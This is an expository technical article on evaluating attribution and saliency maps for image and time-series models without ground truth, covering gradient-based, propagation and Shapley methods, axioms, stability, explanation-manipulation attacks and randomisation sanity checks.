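# Evaluating explanations of deep learning models without ground truth, for images and time series

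## What attribution maps claim, and why no ground truth exists to check them

An attribution map explains a single prediction by a machine-learning model. It gives each part of the input, such as each pixel of a photograph or each time step of an electrocardiogram, a number that represents how much that part mattered to the prediction. For images, the map is usually shown as a heatmap over the picture, and many authors call it a saliency map. Dozens of methods exist for computing these maps. Developers use the maps to find faults in their models, and a physician might use one to see which area of a scan led to a diagnosis.

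Two methods often give different maps for the same network and input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The correct scores, or ground truth, would settle such disagreements, but nobody has them for a trained network, and even defining them takes some care.

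### From a class score to a map

A classifier takes an input x with d features x₁, …, x_d and returns a score for each class, either a probability or the raw number (the logit) from which the network computes that probability. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. An attribution map concerns one of these scores, f(x), usually that of the predicted class. An attribution method takes the model f and the input x and returns a vector (a₁, …, a_d) with one attribution per feature. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines an attribution as a measure of the contribution or relevance of a feature value to the prediction, but each method defines "contribution" differently.

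The simplest candidate is the gradient,

aᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ,

the rate at which the score changes when feature i changes by a tiny amount and all other features stay put. Many implementations drop the sign, and for colour images Simonyan and colleagues, who proposed the method for image classifiers, took the largest absolute value over the three colour channels so that each pixel had one score. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value:

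aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

The analogy is with a linear model, where coefficient times value is exactly the amount that a feature adds to the output.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argued that people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened in its absence. Their method, Integrated Gradients, therefore needs a second input x′, the baseline, which stands for "feature absent" and is often a black image. It accumulates the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

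aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Raw gradient maps of images tend to look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues, in *SmoothGrad* (2017), reduced the speckle by adding random noise to the image many times and averaging the resulting maps:

aᵢ = (1/n) · Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ, with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ.

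*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) reports that a σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values gave the sharpest maps. The same averaging also works with other gradient-based methods. Some versions take absolute values before averaging. Sarpong and Commey show that the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model, whereas the signed average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed copy of the model.

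Guided backpropagation alters the way in which the gradient travels back through the network. Most image networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an incoming value z. In the ordinary backward pass a ReLU lets the signal through only if z was positive. Guided backpropagation adds the condition that the returning signal R must itself be positive:

R_below = R_above if z > 0 and R_above > 0, and 0 otherwise.

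The method can therefore miss features that count against the class, as *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) points out.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score f(x) at the output and shares it out backwards, layer by layer. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units i below it in proportion to what each of them fed into it, which is the activation xᵢ times the connecting weight wᵢⱼ:

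Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ] · Rⱼ.

One variant of LRP adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero, and other variants favour positive contributions. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that LRP reduces to gradient times input when all activation functions are piecewise linear, as ReLUs are. Sarpong and Commey limit this result to ReLU networks that have no bias terms and use the small-constant rule in every layer.

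Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, where a network for images holds a stack of coarse grids Aᵏ, one for each kind of visual pattern it has learned to detect. Each grid receives a weight αₖ, the average of ∂f/∂Aᵏ over all positions in the grid, and the map is

ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ),

enlarged to the size of the image. The result is a soft blob in place of a pixel-by-pixel drawing.

Occlusion needs no gradients at all. It covers a patch p of the input with a replacement value, such as grey, and records the drop in the score:

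aₚ = f(x) − f(x with p replaced).

Shapley-value methods borrow a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Write v(S) for the model's output when the features in the set S have their real values and all others have their baseline values. Now let the features switch from baseline to real value one at a time, in some order, and note how much the output changes when feature i switches. Its score is the average of that change over all d! orders:

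aᵢ = (1/d!) · Σ over orders [v(features before i, and i) − v(features before i)].

An exact calculation takes about 2ᵈ evaluations of the model, which is infeasible for images, so practical versions use sampling or work with larger pieces of the image. Other choices of v average the absent features over the data and can give different scores.

### One small function, two different maps

Shrikumar and colleagues drew a tiny network that shows how far these definitions can come apart. Its output is

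f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂),

which one ReLU is enough to compute, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). The output rises with the sum of the two inputs until the sum reaches 1 and is flat from there on. One may think of a detector for which either of two marks on a scan is sufficient. Let the input be (1, 1), with both marks present, and the baseline (0, 0), with neither. The output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

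At (1, 1) the sum is 2, well inside the flat region. A tiny change to either input leaves the output at 1, so both partial derivatives are zero and the gradient map is (0, 0). Gradient times input is (0, 0) as well.

Occlusion sets one input to its baseline value and leaves the other unchanged. The first input's score is f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0. By symmetry the second input also scores 0, so the map is again (0, 0).

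Integrated Gradients follows the points (α, α) from the baseline to the input. The output along this line is min(1, 2α), so the partial derivative with respect to each input is 1 while α is below ½ and 0 above it. Hence

a₁ = (1 − 0) · (∫ from 0 to ½ of 1 dα + ∫ from ½ to 1 of 0 dα) = 0.5,

and likewise a₂ = 0.5. The two scores add up to f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1, as completeness requires.

Shapley values average each input's credit over the two orders in which x₁ and x₂ can switch on. If x₁ switches on first, the output goes from f(0, 0) = 0 to f(1, 0) = 1, so x₁ gets 1, and switching on x₂ afterwards adds nothing. If x₂ switches on first, the credits are reversed. The average is (0.5, 0.5).

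One map gives both features no importance and the other gives them equal importance, yet both are computed correctly. The gradient measures how the output responds to a very small change in a feature, and occlusion measures how much the output drops when that feature alone is removed. Both are zero here. Integrated Gradients divides the output's whole rise from 0 to 1 between the features as they grow together, and the Shapley value is the average gain when a feature is added at a random point in the order. Under either method, the shares add up to the full rise, so they cannot all be zero.

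Shrikumar and colleagues regard the zeros as a failure because both inputs carry a meaningful signal that these methods miss. This is fair if the reader takes a zero to mean that the feature had nothing to do with the output. But the zeros do describe the function correctly. A developer who wants to know whether a single damaged sensor would change the output needs the answer (0, 0), and (0.5, 0.5) would mislead them.

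The agreement between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values in this example is also somewhat coincidental. Sundararajan and colleagues give the case of min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), again with baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients returns (1, 0), because x₁ is the smaller of the two along the straight line from the baseline to the input and so determines the output. The Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5), because whichever feature is added second produces the whole increase in output. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring one result to the other seems somewhat subjective.

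Choosing a method does not settle the question either, because the attributions also depend on the method's settings. In the first example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the question to what the second mark added given that the first was already there. Integrated Gradients then returns (0, 0), because the output is 1 at both ends of the path and flat in between. With the old baseline, occluding a patch that contains both features lowers the output by f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1, although occluding each feature separately gave a drop of 0. On a photograph, the analogous choices are the colour of the baseline image and the size of the grey square.

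Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share such choices, and otherwise reflects the choices. The example supports this conclusion and also shows that the size and opacity of networks are not the only reasons ground truth is missing. Here the whole function fits on one line and we know everything about it, yet "the correct map" is undefined until someone specifies which question the map should answer.

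### What remains hidden once the question is fixed

Most users ask only loosely which parts of an image the network relied on. Completeness is a natural requirement for the answer, but it does little to determine the scores. Wang and colleagues describe the problem as an underdetermined system, in which d unknown scores only have to add up to a single prediction. In the two-feature example, (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and even (7, −6) all add up to 1. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 unknowns and still only one equation.

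One way to test an attribution map is to remove the features with high scores and check whether the model's prediction gets worse. But the altered image may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may get worse for that reason alone. In the toy example, if the two marks always occur together in real scans, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur, yet occlusion and Shapley values both depend on the model's output there. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they turned to axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished between artefacts of altering the data, faults in the model, and faults in the attribution method.

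Some attribution claims can be checked, because a sufficiently exact question has an exact answer. The gradient, for instance, correctly describes how the output responds to infinitesimal changes in the input. But if a person reads a map more loosely, as showing how much the network relies on each feature, there is no independent record of that reliance to compare it with.

### The data, the model and the viewer

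Without such a record, one might compare a map with at least three other things: the regions of the input that carry information about the label, the regions that the model uses, and the regions that a person expects to matter. These can differ, as they did for a classifier of wolves and huskies. Wang and colleagues recount the observation of Ribeiro and colleagues that the model told the two animals apart by the presence of snow in the background. Both the animal and the snow carry information about the label in such photographs, but the model used the snow, whereas a person would expect the animal to matter.

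Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually computes, and plausibility is how well it matches what a person expects to see. For one of these predictions, a map that gives the snow the highest scores is faithful but implausible, and most viewers would call it a bad explanation. A map that gives the animal's face the highest scores is plausible but unfaithful, and viewers would not learn from it that the classifier may well label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

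Good accuracy does not rule such cases out. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier whose training photographs often show a highway behind the car. Ordinary training does not prevent the model from relying on the highway alone, and its accuracy stays high as long as the test photographs come from the same source. A faithful map is therefore most needed when the model otherwise appears to work well.

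Judging an attribution map by its appearance is unreliable because the model and the attribution method can each be at fault. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) lays out the four combinations. If the model uses the object and the method works, the map highlights the object and the viewer is right to be satisfied. If the model uses the background and the method also fails, the map may still highlight the object, and the viewer is wrongly satisfied. If only one of them is at fault, the map highlights the background, and the viewer cannot tell which one it was. By this count, visual plausibility leads to a correct conclusion in only one of the four cases. An edge detector can also produce a convincing picture by outlining the object, even though it has no access to the network.

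Scoring maps against boxes that people have drawn around objects is more systematic, but it still compares the map with human judgement of where the object is. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also gave weight to the leaf. The leaf lies outside any box around the butterfly, so a score based on the box would penalise the map for highlighting it, even though the leaf may have contributed to the prediction. Dembinsky and colleagues note that such measures are also vulnerable to trivial strategies, such as always highlighting the centre of the picture, where the object tends to be.

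The difference between what the data contain and what the model uses deserves as much attention, though it gets less. When two features carry the same information, a network can reach full accuracy with one and ignore the other. A faithful map gives the ignored feature a score of zero. A scientist using the map to find which measurements are related to a disease would then wrongly conclude that the ignored one is unrelated, even though the map describes the network correctly. For the same reason, an experimenter who plants a signal at a known place in the data does not yet know whether the model uses it.

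### The criteria that stand in for ground truth

Since direct comparison is impossible, researchers check properties that a good map ought to have.

| Criterion | What a good map should satisfy |
|---|---|
| Axioms | The scores obey stated mathematical rules, such as completeness |
| Stability | A slight change to the input that leaves the prediction alone also leaves the map nearly alone |
| Sensitivity to the model | The map changes when random weights replace the learned ones, or when the model learns from random labels |
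| Faithfulness under removal | Removing high-scoring features changes the output more than removing low-scoring ones |
| Localisation | High scores fall in the region that is known, or believed, to matter |
| Simplicity | A small number of features carries most of the total score |
| Usefulness to people | People who have the map predict the model's behaviour, or find its faults, better than people who do not |

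None of these is sufficient. A map with the same score everywhere is perfectly stable, and a map with one bright pixel in a random place is very simple, but neither shows what the model uses. Only sensitivity to the model and faithfulness under removal directly concern this. Localisation is relevant only if there is separate evidence that the model relies on the region, and otherwise it measures plausibility.

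In 2017, *SmoothGrad* listed better metrics for comparing maps among its open problems. Researchers have proposed many since. Dembinsky and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2025 for automatic measures of explanation quality, excluding studies with human participants. They went through 1,459 papers, read 866 in full, and found 362 that proposed a new measure or a variant of an old one. These papers contain more than 400 measures, which the reviewers merged into 41 groups of similar construction. Twenty-five of the groups apply to attribution maps, and the rest apply to other forms of explanation, such as a decision tree that imitates the network.

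The review sorts the groups by the property each one measures, and some count towards more than one. The seven properties are parsimony (a concise explanation), plausibility, coverage (every prediction gets an explanation), fidelity (the review's word for faithfulness), continuity (similar inputs get similar explanations), consistency (repeated runs agree) and efficiency. Fidelity is by far the most popular, with 18 groups measuring it directly and three in part. The reviewers take this as a sign that fidelity is important and that there is no accepted way to measure it.

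A second classification groups measures by how far they must interfere with the model or the data, and is perhaps more useful to someone choosing a test. Thirteen groups need only the explanation and the input. Another 13 also need the model's outputs or internal activations. Seven, including removal tests, alter the input and observe the effect. Six alter the model, for instance by retraining it or randomising its weights. The remaining two require data or a model built so that the important features are known in advance.

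One of those last two groups, comparison with a data set that comes with its own answers, has the most papers, 119. Removal in the order of the scores has 75, and randomising the model's parameters has five. These figures count original proposals and variants, not how often a measure is used. The answers in the 119 papers are of two quite different kinds, synthetic data with a signal in a known place and photographs with human annotations. The review therefore lists this substitute for ground truth under both fidelity and plausibility, and the two are easily confused in it.

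Dembinsky and colleagues add that few of the measures have a threshold above which an explanation counts as good. They advise users to apply several measures and to compare each result with that of a random or naive explanation. They ran no experiments of their own, so we cannot tell from their grouping whether measures of the same property would agree on which map is better.

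## Axioms and stability as requirements on an explanation

An axiom for attribution is a rule that a method's maps must obey for every model and every input. A proof can show whether a method obeys the rule, without anyone knowing the correct map. Stability requires that nearly identical inputs receive nearly identical maps, and checking it usually takes an experiment. Both requirements expose faults, but a method can meet either one and still mislead the person reading the map.

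### Sensitivity, implementation invariance and completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues treat two axioms as fundamental. Sensitivity(a) requires that if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and the model's predictions for them differ, that feature receives a non-zero score. Implementation invariance requires a method to give identical maps for two networks that return the same output for every input, even if their layers and weights differ. A third axiom, completeness, is the requirement already described that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

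The gradient breaks Sensitivity(a) on a one-variable version of the earlier function of two marks on a scan,

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

with baseline 0 and input 2. Here f(0) = 1 − 1 = 0 and f(2) = 1 − 0 = 1, so x must have a non-zero score. But the function rises with slope 1 only until x = 1 and is flat from there on, so the gradient at 2 is 0. Guided backpropagation also returns 0, because the only ReLU is switched off at the input. Integrated Gradients gives 1, the whole rise in the output.

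The axiom is based on a comparison with a baseline. The gradient is calculated without a baseline, so a gradient of zero can violate the axiom and still be calculated correctly.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) breaks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Both networks return 0 when x₁ is below 1, and they return the same value as each other for every other input. At (3, 1), both return 1. In f, the last unit receives 3 from the first branch and −1 from the second, so if the constant gets no share, LRP divides the output in the proportion 3 : −1, giving (1.5, −0.5). Because g subtracts 1 earlier, its first branch contributes 2, so the proportion is 2 : −1 and the map is (2, −1). Integrated Gradients with baseline (0, 0) gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks.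 DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that distributes differences from a baseline, also fails to guarantee the same map for equivalent networks. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP, a popular family of Shapley-value methods, among the methods that pass.

An engineer studying the internals of one particular network might accept such a difference. It is harder to defend when the map is meant to show how much the inputs matter to the output, because both networks give the same output for every input. Training can also end at either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, and the map would then depend on the initial weights.

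Further axioms narrow the choice of method. Sensitivity(b) requires a score of zero for any variable the function does not depend on. Linearity requires the map of a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of their maps. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that play interchangeable roles and have equal values. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients is the only symmetric method that accumulates gradients along a single path. They add that averages over several paths can also satisfy the axioms, and Shapley values are such an average. The axioms therefore rule out neither of the maps that these methods gave for min(x₁, x₂). Wang and colleagues warn that the axioms may be necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

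### The baseline remains a free choice

The axioms do not determine which baseline to use. In the one-variable example, completeness fixes the score at f(2) − f(x′), which is 1 for a baseline of 0, 0.5 for a baseline of 0.5, and 0 for a baseline of 1, and all three scores satisfy the axioms. Integrated Gradients also includes the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so any pixel equal to its baseline value scores exactly zero. With a black baseline, perfectly black fur in a photograph of a black cat therefore scores zero, however much the network relies on it.

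Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score close to zero and contains no signal. A low score is not enough, they explain, because a tiny, carefully designed perturbation can push a class score to zero in an image full of other content, and traces of that content may then appear in the map. Black images and random noise both meet the second condition, since neither contains an object. One advantage they mention for black is that edges may look cleaner in the resulting maps, but this concerns plausibility. In an ImageNet example from *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017), two baselines gave visibly different Integrated Gradients maps of the same prediction.

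### What complete and linear methods cannot tell a user

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that when a method is both complete and linear, a positive score does not in general imply that raising the feature would raise the output, nor does a zero score imply that changing the feature would make no difference. People often make both inferences. The paper's definition of completeness allows an average over many baselines. Its definition of linearity is narrower than the axiom above and applies only when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Each feature must then receive the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

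Two models with a single feature show the mechanism. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B is f(x) = 3x up to x = ½ and f(x) = 2 − x beyond it. Both return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But near the input, A rises and B falls. If the output were the probability of getting a loan and the feature were income, the map would be the same even though a slightly higher income would help the applicant under A and hurt them under B. With more features, if both models ignore all but one, linearity makes the two maps identical for every feature.

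The general theorem assumes a sufficiently rich class of models. For any behaviour the user wants to test near the input, the class must contain a function that behaves that way there and continues elsewhere as two linear pieces. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition for piecewise linear behaviour. Linear models do not meet it, and the usual methods recover their behaviour. The proof also assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood being tested, as a black image usually does.

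Suppose a user must decide from the map alone whether the output rises or falls with a feature near the input. By the theorem, the user's lowest probability of a correct answer among rising models and the lowest among falling models add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin already achieves this sum (½ + ½), as does always answering "rises" (1 + 0), so "no better than random guessing" means that no way of reading the map has a better worst-case guarantee than ignoring it.

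This result concerns worst cases, and a network trained on real data need not be one. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for the simple family of models axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, the input at 1 and a suitable baseline, the score has the opposite sign to the slope in between a quarter and a half of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of small images, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range to see how the output changed. Integrated Gradients and SHAP came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments, both at telling whether to raise or lower a feature and at telling whether the output was sensitive to it. On some of the tables, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs near the input) did much better. On the images, all the methods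 were near chance. The image results are weaker evidence about practical use than the table results, because the experiments varied single pixels and people usually read a heatmap by region.

Under the theorem, Integrated Gradients still correctly divides the difference between f(x) and f(x′) among the features. The gradient reliably shows how the output responds to infinitesimal changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. If the output cannot change faster than the input, their formula implies that five random trials detect with about 92 per cent probability whether a 5 per cent change in one feature can move the output by 1 per cent. For ten features at once, such as the pixels of a watermark, they calculate that a detection rate above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 trials. The number of trials required grows exponentially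 with the number of features, so this method is impractical for producing a whole map.

### Maps that change while predictions do not

The usual measure of stability is max-sensitivity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define as the largest change in the map within a small ball around the input:

SENS_max(x, r) = max over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖a(y) − a(x)‖,

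where a(x) is the map for x and r is the radius of the ball. They estimate it by sampling points from the ball, which can miss the worst point and so tends to make a map look more stable than it is.

The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is again a small example. At x = 1.01, the gradient is 0 everywhere within a radius of 0.005, so the max-sensitivity is 0. A ball of radius 0.02 extends below x = 1, where the gradient is 1, so the max-sensitivity jumps to 1 even though the output changes by at most 0.01. A trained ReLU network has very many kinks like the one at x = 1.

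Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for nearby inputs of this kind. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet classified correctly and computed maps with the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. An algorithm then altered each photograph in up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that changed the map most, while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value and the predicted class the same. One version lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, another shifted the map's centre of mass, and a third moved the scores towards a chosen region. In one example, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the highlighted area had moved to a cloud above it.

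When Ghorbani and colleagues moved every pixel value up or down by 8 units at random, without searching for a damaging change, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed the same on average for all three methods. However, an appendix notes that these random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and disturbed them mostly in local pockets. The deliberate attacks shifted the overall shape as well. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

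Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. Their algorithm adjusts the image to minimise

‖a(x_new) − a_target‖² + γ · ‖f(x_new) − f(x)‖²,

where f now stands for the network's outputs for all classes and γ sets the weight given to keeping them constant. For each of six methods, including Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP, they altered 100 photographs so that each would produce the map of a different photograph. A picture of a dog, for instance, received the map of a cat. The changes were hardly visible, the predicted class never changed, and the median change in the outputs was of the order of 0.001. They obtained comparable results with three other networks. For one demonstration they chose as the target a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated".

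Their explanation is geometric. The images for which the network gives exactly the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it leaves the score unchanged but changes the gradient's direction a lot. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the change in the gradient's direction is at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. Ghorbani and colleagues add that the number of input features matters, since many tiny changes to pixels can add up to a large change in the gradient. Consistent with this, the small images in CIFAR-10 were harder to attack than those in ImageNet.

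### The input-shift test

Kindermans and colleagues tested a different kind of stability, in which the data are merely written in another code. They trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and built a second network with the same weights, whose first-layer biases cancel the shift:

b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm,

where m is the vector added to every image. The two networks give the same output for corresponding images and have the same gradients, so a difference between their maps cannot reflect any difference in how they respond to the digits.

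A linear model on a two-pixel image shows what can go wrong. Let f₁(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂, and let the image be (1, 0), a white pixel next to a black one. Gradient times input gives (2, 0), which assigns all the credit to the white pixel. Subtracting 1 from each pixel turns the image into (0, −1), and the matching model is f₂(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 5. Both models output 2, but gradient times input is now (0, −3), so the white pixel gets no credit and the black pixel gets a negative score.

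On MNIST, gradient times input, LRP, and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline failed in this way. The gradient and guided backpropagation passed, as did Integrated Gradients with a baseline set to the darkest value in the data. SmoothGrad had the same result as the method whose maps it averaged. When Kindermans and colleagues replaced the uniform shift with a faint drawing of a cat, Integrated Gradients failed with both baselines, and the cat appeared in the explanation of a digit.

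These failures come more from the choice of baseline than from the formula of Integrated Gradients. Zero means black in the first coding and white in the second, so a user who keeps the all-zero baseline has switched from a black reference image to a white one. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists an axiom that covers this case, affine scale invariance: if one shifts or stretches the input and the baseline together and adjusts the model to match, the scores must stay the same. Integrated Gradients satisfies this axiom, so shifting the baseline by the same drawing of a cat would have removed the cat from the map, but the user has to know about the shift to do this. Gradient times input has no baseline to adjust, so its result depends on an arbitrary choice of which pixel value to call zero.

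### Whether an unstable map is a wrong map

Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a useless map that is the same for every input has a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible value. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a map should be erratic if the model it describes responds erratically.

Ghorbani and colleagues take a similar view of their own experiments. The gradient maps before and after the attack are both correct, and they differ because the network behaves differently at the two images. In the one-variable example, the right slope is 1 at 0.99 and 0 at 1.01, so an explanation that gave the same slope at both points for the sake of stability would be wrong at one or both of them. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a related proof by Fokkema and colleagues that methods whose maps vary continuously with the input can fail to indicate the right direction of change near a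 decision boundary, where that direction switches.

I think the objection succeeds against stability as a test of faithfulness, but a physician reading a scan still needs a stable explanation. The physician wants to know which tissue led to the diagnosis, and an answer that holds for one exact array of pixels but not for a second scan with slightly different noise is of little use, even if it is correct. High max-sensitivity is therefore a reason not to generalise from the map, whether the model or the explanation method causes it.

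One response is to smooth the map. When Yeh and colleagues averaged gradient maps over noisy copies of MNIST digits, max-sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23. Infidelity, their measure of how badly a map predicts the effect of changing the input, also fell, from 4.12 to 1.84. For gradient times input on CIFAR-10, however, max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15. The MNIST results show that a map can become more stable without becoming less accurate. Sarpong and Commey argue that the real conflict is between describing the model at the point x and describing it on average over a neighbourhood of x.

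A smoothed map explains a smoothed version of the network, but a reader may take it as an explanation of the network itself. Dombrowski and colleagues make this substitution explicit by replacing every ReLU with softplus, a rounded version without the kink, but only while computing the map. This made the maps much harder to manipulate, and lowering the sharpness of the curve recovered the original maps of manipulated images. But the map then explains the rounded network, while the original network still makes the predictions.

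The more consistent remedy is to smooth the model itself, so that the map describes the same function that makes the predictions. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, start from the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which records how fast the gradient changes. If its size never exceeds H*, moving the input along a path of length L changes the gradient map by at most H* · L. They therefore kept the Hessian small by penalizing large weights, replacing ReLU with softplus, and directly penalizing an estimate of the Hessian during training. On CIFAR-10, they added noise weak enough to leave the network's output approximately unchanged and compared the maps before and after. The maps changed significantly less in these networks than in an ordinary one, and combining all three measures worked best. Yeh and colleagues report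 that adversarial training, in which the network learns from deliberately perturbed inputs, also makes gradient maps more stable and more faithful.

Only someone who can retrain the model can use this remedy, and the retrained network may rely on different features from the original. The remedy also does not protect against a dishonest owner. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that a model's outputs on realistic data do not determine its derivatives in the directions in which such data never vary. A lender could therefore train a credit model that makes the same discriminatory decisions as before but whose gradient maps highlight harmless features.

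## Randomising the weights or the labels

A randomisation test destroys what the network has learned, so the map should change a great deal, whereas in a stability test it should stay nearly the same. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two randomisation tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, and the other trains a new copy of the network on shuffled labels. If a method's maps look the same afterwards, they cannot be showing what the network learned from its data.

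### Replacing the weights

The parameter randomisation test compares two maps of the same image, one from the trained network and one from a network of the same architecture in which some or all weights are random. In the cascading version, the experimenter randomises the layers cumulatively, from the output layer down to the first, and computes a new map at each stage. In the independent version, the experimenter randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others, which helps to show which layers the map depends on.

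In their ImageNet experiments, Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3 in 17 stages. The top five predictions of this widely used classifier include the correct label for 93.9 per cent of test images. They also trained two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution with mean 0, and a uniform distribution led to the same findings.

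Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of the maps in four ways. Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels by score in each map and correlates their ranks. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed. They calculated it once with the signs of the scores and once with absolute values, and the two versions can disagree completely. Suppose three pixels score (4, −3, 1) before randomisation and (−4, 3, 1) after it. The absolute values are identical, so the absolute correlation is 1, but the signed order is reversed, so the signed correlation is −1.

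The structural similarity index (SSIM) is a measure from image processing that aims to predict how similar two pictures look to a person. It compares small windows at the same position in both pictures. For windows u and v,

SSIM(u, v) = [(2μᵤμᵥ + c₁)(2σᵤᵥ + c₂)] / [(μᵤ² + μᵥ² + c₁)(σᵤ² + σᵥ² + c₂)],

where μ is the mean of a window, σ² its variance, σᵤᵥ the covariance of the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that prevent division by a number near zero. The first pair of factors compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The average over all windows is 1 for identical pictures and near 0 for unrelated ones.

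The fourth measure uses histograms of gradients, which here are changes in brightness across the picture, not derivatives of a class score. It divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records the directions in which brightness changes within each cell, and correlates the two maps' records. This measure and SSIM are suited to natural images, so Adebayo and colleagues used them only for ImageNet.

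To calibrate the measures, the paper compared maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. All four averages were within 0.005 of zero, so a high value indicates that two maps share some structure. But that structure may come from the photograph, which both maps have in common, rather than from the network. The paper sets no value below which a method passes.

### Which maps changed

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed clearly. The guided backpropagation maps did not change in any of the networks, however many layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues found that, for a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights, which cannot have learned anything about bones.

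Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible in the maps after several blocks of layers had been randomised. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and histograms of gradients all reflected this resemblance to the original maps. However, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, and on Inception v3 its curve for these two methods coincided with the one for the gradient. Looking only at the brightness of the heatmap would therefore miss a change that is obvious in the signed scores.

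Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure. Its SSIM stayed high on Inception v3, close to the values for guided backpropagation, although Adebayo and colleagues conclude that it passes. Randomising one layer at a time gave much the same results as the cascade.

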